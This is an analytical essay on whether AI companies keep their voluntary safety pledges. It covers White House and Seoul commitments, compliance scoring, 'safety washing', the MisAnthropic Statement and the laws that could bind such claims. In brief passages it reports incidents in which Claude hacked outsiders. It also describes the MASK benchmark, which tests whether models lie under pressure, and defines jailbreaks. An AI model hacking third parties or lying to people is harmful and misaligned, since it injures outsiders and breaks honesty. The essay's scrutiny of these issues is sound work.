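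Asking for such a law is weaker evidence of sincerity, because rules can also protect the companies that ask for them. Axios reported that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and argued that large labs could absorb costs that small developers couldn't. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would answer much of this objection, but he leaves it to a regulator to decide which companies those are.

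The details of a company's lobbying are more informative than its general support for regulation. In his November essay, Amodei says federal rules should be a minimum and states should remain free to go further. The bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress drew criticism in October for overriding state laws. One of its main lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, according to UA.News. If the revised text protects stricter state laws, it will support Amodei's account of what the company wants.

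## Measuring whether companies keep their safety promises

Outsiders can often check whether a company did what it promised, even though its motives are hard to establish. Researchers usually break a promise into yes-or-no questions, called indicators, then look for published evidence on each one and add up the scores. For example, a promise to protect a model's weights from theft is hard to grade directly, so a researcher can ask whether the company limits access to staff who need it and whether it has a programme to detect disloyal insiders.

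This method gives a zero both to companies that do nothing and to companies that do the work but don't disclose it. It can also favour companies that hide their failures. For instance, outsiders know about Anthropic's late evaluations only because Anthropic disclosed them.

### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made a joint pledge to the US government in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, among them Nvidia and Palantir, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024. The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

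1. test models for dangers, with help from outside experts (known as red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. protect proprietary and unreleased model weights;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on significant new models;
7. research risks to society, such as discrimination;
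8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Many of these commitments apply only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the second group of companies joined, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on evidence up to the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and counted only what the companies had published about themselves, not leaks or news reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

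The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple scored lowest with four.

Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference seems to come from Palantir. They list it among eleven companies with no marks but show it with all three in their chart, and counting those marks raises the average from 17% to 22.9%.

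Both figures are low, but companies have a good reason to say little about security, because details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that, for each of the three marks, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably disclose more.

The best result, 92.2% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is somewhat inflated because companies that don't make audio or image models got these marks automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review for governments, repeats this ranking, with labelling at the top and weight security at the bottom.

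A company can score low without having broken a promise. Wang and colleagues graded each company's flagship model, whether or not it was powerful enough for the pledge to cover it. Apple has probably never released a model beyond the industry frontier, so it may have lost several marks for promises that, under the July 2023 wording, didn't yet apply to it. The companies also had never promised to publish anything about their compliance, except under the sixth commitment.

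A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better. They also scored companies fairly generously. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. But they didn't accept every company's claims. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but got no mark because it hadn't said that the programme covered its AI systems.

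### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". According to the UK government, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. They promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Other companies joined later, bringing the total to 20.

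Publishing a safety framework is among the easiest promises to check. At the February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of their promise. That November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework.

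METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names the twelve companies that had published a safety policy by December. The signatories missing from that list are 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). So ten months after the deadline, only 60% of the signatories had published a policy. Some of the others, such as Inflection, had largely stopped competing at the frontier, so their failure to publish matters less. Mistral and Z.ai were still competing, and neither had published a safety policy by June 2026.

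A company that hasn't published a safety framework may still have one. Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the riskiest models to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have given regulators a framework that it hasn't published. That would be better than having none, but it wouldn't fulfill Mistral's promise in Seoul to publish one.

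Publishing a safety framework is weak evidence that the framework is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall by adopting methods their peers already use.

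One study found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing, and that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Such wording makes a framework nearly impossible to break, because a company that has promised only to consider pausing can keep its promise without pausing. The study also scored only what companies wrote, so a company could get full marks for its framework and then ignore it.

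### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, published this fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, including safety tests, whistleblower protection and military work, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

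| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Seoul commitments | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Signed, framework published | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Signed, framework published | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Signed, framework published | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Signed, framework published | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Signed, no framework published | Yes |
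| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Not signed | No |
| xAI | F | D | Signed, framework published | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not signed | No |
| Mistral | F | F | Signed, no framework published | No |

These grades measure how responsible the experts consider a company, not whether it keeps its promises. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a D- for their safety frameworks. Neither had published one, but only Z.ai had promised to. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, though a company that declined to sign broke no commitment.

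The survey fills some of the gaps in what companies publish. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, which is much more informative than saying nothing on its website. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had implemented most of the safeguards in their frameworks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still doing so. But the institute can't verify these answers and acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

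Mistral objected to its grade, arguing in a statement to Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Those customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. That is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul. Axios also noted that several of the graders are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk.

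Some of the institute's summary judgments warrant caution. For example, it lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among companies that "previously banned military applications", though neither ever banned all military work. Changes between editions are also hard to interpret because the institute added two indicators in 2026, covering military use and major safety incidents. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could reflect worse conduct, the new indicators or both.

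### Four promises in detail

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It announced that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. The promise was unusually specific. Because the 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by that month, the promised amount became a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI grew.

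In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. That August he restated the pledge as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and wrongly claimed that OpenAI had said so the previous July. The original pledge was for research on controlling superintelligent AI, while "safety efforts" could include testing ordinary products before release. The original four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the total. But it is not known to have published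 how much computing power it has used for this research, so nobody outside the company can check whether it has kept either version of the pledge.

The second promise concerns system cards, which Google calls model cards. Under the sixth White House commitment, Google had promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without one. Google said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April and a longer technical report, with results on dangerous capabilities, in June.

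In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google answered that it was fulfilling them and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks. Google has since published the documents, and the White House text sets no deadline for them, so a grader who checks only whether a report exists would give Google credit. But the stated purpose of the sixth commitment was to help users understand the systems they use. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available to the public, although Google called the release experimental, and for three weeks its users had no report to read.

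OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and published no system card at all. A spokesperson said that it wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate card. Whether that broke the White House commitment depends on what "current" means in the phrase "current industry frontier":

- If it means the frontier of July 2023, the pledge covers GPT-4.1, because it was clearly more powerful than GPT-4.
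- If the frontier moves as new models come out, the pledge doesn't cover it, because OpenAI itself already had stronger reasoning models.

The second reading better fits a promise that the companies intended to keep until regulation replaced it. But it also lets a company release a very capable model without a report if a more capable model already exists. A month later, OpenAI added some safety results for GPT-4.1 to a new public web page, but it is not known to have published a full system card.

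xAI came closest to missing a promise outright. It had signed in Seoul, and on the day of the February 2025 deadline it had only an eight-page draft, which applied to future models that it was not yet developing. The draft didn't explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards, which signatories had promised to set out. xAI wrote that it would publish a revised version within three months, and then missed that deadline in May without any public explanation. The finished framework came out in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline.

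xAI has thus kept the promise to publish, late. The Future of Life Institute still finds no procedure in xAI's framework that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release, which leaves the thresholds with little effect.

### One commitment, two graders

Graders can agree on every fact about a company and still give it very different marks. Suppose two graders assess Anthropic on the fourth Seoul commitment as of December 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the commitment as a promise to set out "explicit processes" for models whose risks reach a threshold, including processes to continue developing and deploying them "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below" it. The graders turn this into three questions.

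| Question | First grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Has Anthropic published a process for models that reach a threshold? | Yes. Its policy has a plan for each of four thresholds and requires regular Risk Reports. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| Does the process let Anthropic continue only if it judges the remaining risk tolerable? | Yes. Each report must explain why the benefits justify the risks, and the Seoul text lets companies set their own limits. | No. Anthropic can report that the risk is high and continue anyway. |
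| Has Anthropic acted accordingly? | Yes. No public evidence shows that it released a model it considered too dangerous, and it delayed training one in November. | No mark. Only Anthropic has the evidence needed to judge. |
| **Score** | **3 out of 3** | **1 out of 3** |

The second grader has the better argument on the second question. The signatories promised not to go ahead if they couldn't keep the risk below the threshold, and Anthropic removed its version of that promise in February 2026. The first grader can reply that the signatories kept the right to judge the risk themselves, and that a company may decide a high risk is tolerable when its competitors' models are just as dangerous.

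On the third question, the graders disagree about who has the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they did not find sufficient public evidence, so the second grader is right under their rule. The Future of Life Institute assumes official reports are truthful, which favours the first grader.

Graders often disagree. Wang and colleagues' two graders initially gave the same mark in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. Two people who each awarded about half of the marks at random would agree about half the time, so the graders' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Later discussion may have removed some of the errors.

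Each indicator in that study is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is a single mark and means very little. The 21-mark gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too wide for such disagreements to explain, although it is still unclear which promises applied to Apple.

### Which promises companies keep

Companies most reliably keep promises that require little of them or help them sell their products. In Wang and colleagues' study, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, which is also advertising. All but Apple listed uses their models were unsuitable for. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing safety information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US government.

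The companies did much worse on promises that give outsiders information or influence. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the US government, and half of the companies earned no marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. In 2023, four leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in England to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access has since improved at some companies, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers now praise OpenAI's external testing.

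One exception to the pattern is that no company earned the mark for helping citizens understand AI, although this work is neither expensive nor secret. That may be due more to a vague promise and strict grading than to the companies' conduct.

The scoring method could also explain part of the pattern. Outsiders can easily check whether a company published a report, but they can't see most of the work behind good security, so promises to publish would score better even if companies worked equally hard on both. The low scores for weight security are therefore a strong reason to ask companies for more evidence, but they only weakly suggest that most companies left their models unprotected.

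The Superalignment pledge is more worrying in this respect, because the evidence against OpenAI came from people who knew the team's work rather than from missing documents. Computing power used for safety research can't be used for products, so such a promise becomes harder to keep whenever the company is short of computing power. Promises to pause have the same problem on a larger scale, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned theirs. Compliance studies don't count these changes as breaches.

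Failures to keep a promise are much easier to see when the promise includes dates or numbers. xAI had set a deadline, so critics could show that it was late, and OpenAI had named a percentage and a purpose, so they could challenge Altman's restatement. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what would count as fulfilling them, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they did for each one. Anthropic already has a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its voluntary commitments. If every signatory had to publish such a page, a blank entry would be much stronger evidence that a company had done nothing.

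## What counts as safety washing

*Safety washing* means presenting a company, product or piece of research as safer, or as doing more for safety, than it is. A company that misses a safety promise because it ran short of money or changed its mind is not necessarily safety washing, since neither reason is dishonest. Critics apply the term to anything from one benchmark result to a company's whole public image, and these accusations need different kinds of evidence.

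### Where the term comes from

Writers usually credit the word *greenwashing* to Jay Westerveld, an American environmentalist. In 1986 he criticised hotels for asking guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet, when the practice mainly saved the hotels money on laundry.

By 2018 critics were making a similar complaint about AI. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner argued that ethical guidelines were becoming a way to avoid binding rules and warned of *ethics washing*. He proposed signs of a serious commitment, including independent oversight and a stable list of standards. Google's AI Principles had a clear list of excluded uses, but no outside body oversaw them and Google could shorten the list on its own. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of a European Union expert group, applied the term to the group's guidelines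 after it replaced the "red lines" he had worked on with "critical concerns".

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agreed that companies used the language of ethics for their own ends, but objected when critics dismissed moral philosophy itself as a corporate tool. People could make the same mistake about safety by dismissing a useful measure, such as a good filter against biological weapons, because the company that built it also advertises it.

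In *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Scholl (2022) applied the idea of greenwashing to AI safety. His example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which spent little on a butterfly reserve and a great deal on advertising it. As AI safety attracted more money and talent, he expected more people to portray themselves or their projects as more useful for safety than they were. He also allowed that greenwashing can do some good and that some of the people involved sincerely care, so on his account a company can be safety washing even if its people are sincere.

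### Capability research presented as safety research

In the comments on that post, Dan Hendrycks, who leads the non-profit Center for AI Safety, recommended a questionnaire in which researchers who claim that a paper reduces catastrophic risk from AI would have to explain how. But an inventive researcher can come up with a way that almost any paper reduces risk, so such a questionnaire could produce more safety washing.

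Hendrycks and others later tried measurement instead. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked at benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. When a new model does better on a safety benchmark, its developer can announce progress on safety, although the model may simply be better at everything. To separate the two, they built a capabilities score:

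1. Collect the results of dozens of models on ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge.
2. Arrange them in a table *X* with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that each has the same average and spread.
3. Find the set of weights *w* (of fixed total length) for which the weighted sums *Xw* differ most from model to model. This is the first step of a standard method called principal component analysis.
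4. Use each model's weighted sum as its capabilities score. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so this single number captures most of the differences between models.

They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. For *n* models without ties, this is 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

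In a hypothetical example, five models are numbered from weakest to strongest. Ranked from lowest score to highest on a truthfulness quiz, they place 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. The squared differences between capability rank and score rank add up to 2, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), they place 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, so the squared differences add up to 26 and the correlation is −0.3. A developer that releases a sixth, larger model can expect a better result on the quiz without doing any safety work, but not on the jailbreak test.

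Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and the amount of computing power used in training. These benchmarks included TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and a set of questions about everyday moral judgment. Resistance to jailbreaks and most measures of social bias did not correlate highly with capability. More capable models knew more of the information useful for making weapons, so tests of that knowledge showed them to be less safe in that respect.

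The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when a model knows more answers. It correlated strongly with capability, while a measure of calibration error alone did not.

A high correlation between safety scores and capability is a warning sign because companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable. The scores will probably rise anyway, so money meant for safety may pay for work that companies would have funded regardless, even if no one is lying. Ren and colleagues want safety research to make "differential progress", which means improving safety beyond what general improvements already deliver.

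A safety property that correlates with model size can still matter to users. A hospital wants a chatbot that doesn't repeat medical myths, and it has no reason to care whether safety research or size made the chatbot accurate. The correlation is useful for judging how much credit the developer's safety work deserves, but not for judging whether the product is good enough for the hospital.

The correlation also doesn't establish what caused the improvement. The companies with the most computing power may do the most safety training too, so both scores could rise together even if scale alone did nothing for safety. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good either, since a benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero.

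In 2025, some of the same researchers applied their own advice in a benchmark called MASK, which measures honesty separately from accuracy. It first asks a model questions in a neutral setting to establish what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. A statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts that belief. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a developer that cites a high truthfulness score as evidence of honesty is claiming too much.

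### Policies that nobody follows, and policies that don't work

Organisation theory helps more than benchmarks, which can't determine whether a company overstates its own safety. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them, and then keep those policies from interfering with daily work. OpenAI's reported failure to give its Superalignment team the promised computing power would be such a gap between policy and practice.

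In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described another gap, in which staff follow the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose. They expected this to become more common as audits and reporting rules made it harder to ignore a policy altogether. Compliance studies mostly miss this gap because they count a company that publishes every promised report as fully compliant, even if the reports never change a decision.

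Insiders have described this second gap at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. Evan Hubinger, a team lead at Anthropic, replied publicly that the company was "trying its best" but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

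A month later Anthropic published a Public Benefit Report whose first part is titled "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". Read alone, that heading sharply contradicts Hubinger's comment. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, reads the heading as an objective and calls the disclosures under it sobering, so the report probably misleads few people who read all of it, though the heading could mislead someone who reads no further.

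People also disagree about what safety policies are for. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that, behind a "veneer of safety", Anthropic has always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, Anthropic could follow its policy fully and still fail many of the people its products affect. But the policy is openly about catastrophic risk, so her criticism applies more to the company's priorities than to its honesty.

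### A four-part test

A charge of safety washing should meet four conditions:

1. The company has made a public claim about safety.
2. Some audience relies on the claim, for example when choosing an employer, a supplier or an investment.
3. The claim exceeds what the company does, or what its work achieves.
4. The company knows this, or should know it.

The third condition covers both of the gaps above, because it applies to claims about practice, such as "we test every model", and to claims about effect, such as "our tests keep the risk low". The fourth condition excludes honest mistakes but doesn't require an intention to deceive. Claims about practice meet it more easily, because a company knows what it does but may know no better than anyone else whether it works. Courts ask some similar questions about misleading statements, but a claim can be safety washing without being unlawful.

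| Case | Claim, and who relies on it | Does the claim exceed practice or effect? | Does the company know? | Safety washing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google announces new principles without its weapons pledge | The remaining principles; staff and the public | No, since they promise nothing about weapons | Doesn't arise | No, though Hassabis's "nothing's changed" comes close |
| OpenAI's 20% of compute for Superalignment | A fixed share; recruits and researchers | Yes, according to unnamed sources | Yes, it allocates the compute | Probably, if the sources are right |
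| OpenAI's "red lines" in an all-lawful-purposes contract | Three limits without exceptions; staff and the public | Yes in February; less so on surveillance after the March additions | It should, having the full contract | Probably, for the first announcement |
| OpenAI's mission loses "safely" | A line on a tax form; few readers | No, since the edit removes a claim | Doesn't arise | No |
| Anthropic warns of catastrophe while building AI | That AI is safer with Anthropic at the frontier; staff, investors and the public | Disputed | It knows its safety work is unfinished | Unproven as a general charge |

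Deleting a safety promise usually narrows the gap between what a company says and what it does, so it is close to the opposite of safety washing, even when the deletion makes the company more dangerous. The company could still be safety washing later if it kept using the reputation it gained from the old promise.

OpenAI may have fully intended to deliver the 20% of compute it promised in July 2023. If so, the safety washing would have begun only when the company turned down the team's requests while still taking credit for the pledge.

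### OpenAI's mission statement

US charities describe their mission each year on a public tax form. On the forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, drops the word "safely" and gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Sam Altman signed that form on 17 November 2025.

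Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change and wrote about it on The Fletcher School's website. He thought it mattered because it coincided with OpenAI's turn towards profit and with lawsuits over the safety of its products. Fortune (2026) made the same connection and reported that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing. That may be wrong, because an automated summary on the site Rosa Del Mar dates the word to the 2022 form, which would mean it appeared in only two filings.

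The new wording is nearly the same as the mission sentence that has been in OpenAI's charter since 2018, which also lacks "safely", so somebody may have copied that sentence onto the form. The removal of "safely" is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety. The removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" deserves more attention, because that phrase described a limit on the organisation's motives, and OpenAI had just restructured itself to give investors a share of the profits.

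### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" after it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". A preamble explains that they chose Anthropic over rivals in the same race because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company".

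At least 80 prominent people had signed the petition when The National published *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The total later passed 1,000, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which led the effort. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Metzinger, the critic of ethics washing. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also signed, four months after their institute's index had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies with a grade of only C+.

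The number of signatures is weak evidence for any particular charge, because the signatories want different things. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, notes that Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for faster AI development, signed alongside Émile Torres, one of that movement's best-known critics. Verdon objects that Anthropic might lock other companies into safety requirements. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the text too strong to sign.

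The number of people who didn't sign is just as hard to interpret. Hendrycks wrote that many safety groups agreed in private but feared for their relationships or future funding. The Center for AI Safety adds that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are "roughly its sole funder". Outsiders can't check what unnamed groups said in private, but the conflict of interest is real and will grow if the co-founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their shares.

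The charge that Anthropic changed its policy quietly is wrong about the largest change, the end of its promise to pause. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary, accepts that Anthropic didn't hide this change and that its chief science officer explained it to TIME. The charge fits some earlier edits better, such as the 2024 exception for competitors, which Anthropic put in a footnote, and the narrower security standard in 2025, which it called a minor revision.

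The charge about racing has good support, much of it from Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's share prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn in public about self-improving AI but "in private" boast of it to investors as a competitive advantage. But a prospectus is public, so Anthropic has made both statements at least partly in the open. It is therefore hard to argue that the company concealed its position, though someone who hears only the warnings may not realise how hard it is pushing.

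Mint also reports the Center for AI Safety's allegation that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. If true, this would meet the four-part test most clearly, because a company knows what it asks legislators to change. But Anthropic backed SB 53, the California law that passed, so judging the allegation would require the details of each proposed amendment.

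Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the letter judges the company's stance and isn't a technical test of its models. According to Exame, Hendrycks argues that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments. His argument is a reason to trust Anthropic less, but it doesn't show that the company's models are unsafe.

### How Anthropic answers

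Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement, but it had answered similar charges after Coxon resigned. A spokesperson said then that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace the release of powerful models, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Dario Amodei gave a fuller reply in October to Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had listed conduct that he thought contradicted Anthropic's image. Calvin's list included computing deals worth $500 billion and a letter telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked that letter back. Amodei responded with a list of Anthropic's choices that included supporting export controls, refusing to sell to companies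 based in China, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

The Pentagon dispute is better evidence for Anthropic, because the company could have avoided a large loss by signing. It shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss to keep a limit it has published. It doesn't settle whether building self-improving AI is responsible, the question most of the signatories who fear that technology care about.

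Anthropic's underlying defence predates these disputes. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that the company believed it had to build advanced models itself to lead on safety. If that belief is true, Anthropic can consistently warn of catastrophe while building the technology. Even if the belief is false and Anthropic has made a terrible mistake, it has been open about its reasoning. Either way, the warnings alone can't be safety washing, because a company that says its technology might kill everyone isn't overstating how safe it is.

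### An accusation that no conduct could answer

Critics have accused Anthropic both of exaggerating AI's dangers and of making them seem manageable. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed that the company was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, writing that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". The commentator Liron Shapira also thinks that Anthropic's staff are sincere, but he considers this part of the problem. He calls it "tractability washing" because, if worried experts keep building AI, everyone else concludes that the dangers must be manageable.

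Between them, these critics would condemn Anthropic whether its warnings were true or false. They can also dismiss each costly precaution as advertising, and Amodei conceded that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his list. The company's conduct can be evidence of safety washing only if some conduct could count as evidence against it.

The four-part test avoids some of this because it applies to particular claims, and a critic can state in advance what would refute each one. OpenAI could answer the charge about its compute promise by publishing how much computing power the research received, and the charge about its red lines by publishing the contract. A critic who thinks nobody should build superintelligence won't accept anything short of stopping. That is a serious moral position, but it objects to the work itself, and presenting it as a charge of safety washing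 obscures the disagreement.

The charge of safety washing falls mostly on companies that talk about safety. DeepSeek has published no safety framework and makes few safety promises, so it could hardly be guilty of safety washing, yet the Future of Life Institute gave it an F. Much of the evidence against Anthropic comes from its own reports, its prospectus and employees who speak freely. If critics mainly use such openness against the companies that practise it, companies will disclose less.

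Disclosure should therefore count in a company's favour under the third condition. A company that reports a shortfall no longer claims more than it does, provided the report reaches the people who heard the original claim. For example, a risk warning deep in a prospectus doesn't fully correct a slogan in a recruitment advertisement. Critics can also grade silence separately, as the Future of Life Institute does, so that a company can't improve its standing by withdrawing its promises and publishing nothing.

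The MisAnthropic Statement's organisers can fairly reply that a company that gains more than its rivals from a reputation for safety should expect closer scrutiny of that reputation. This is a reason to check Anthropic's claims more often than DeepSeek's, but not to judge the same conduct more harshly because Anthropic disclosed it.

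## When a safety statement binds in law

Taking a company to court over a safety statement depends on a law that either requires the company to do what it published or penalises it for misleading people. Some of these laws are decades old and apply to every business, while others are specific to AI developers.

| Law | What someone must prove | Who can act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A large AI developer published no safety framework, didn't follow its own, or made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
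| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful or unfair business practice, or one likely to deceive the public | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; private parties who lost money or property | Court orders and restitution; in government cases, also up to $2,500 per violation |
| Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order to stop; more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks the order |
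| Section 11 of the Securities Act | An important false statement or misleading omission in the registration papers for a share sale | People who bought those shares | The fall in the shares' value, measured from no more than the offering price |
| Rule 10b-5 under the Securities Exchange Act | An important false statement, made knowingly or recklessly, that investors relied on and lost money by | Investors; the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has less to prove | Compensation or fines |
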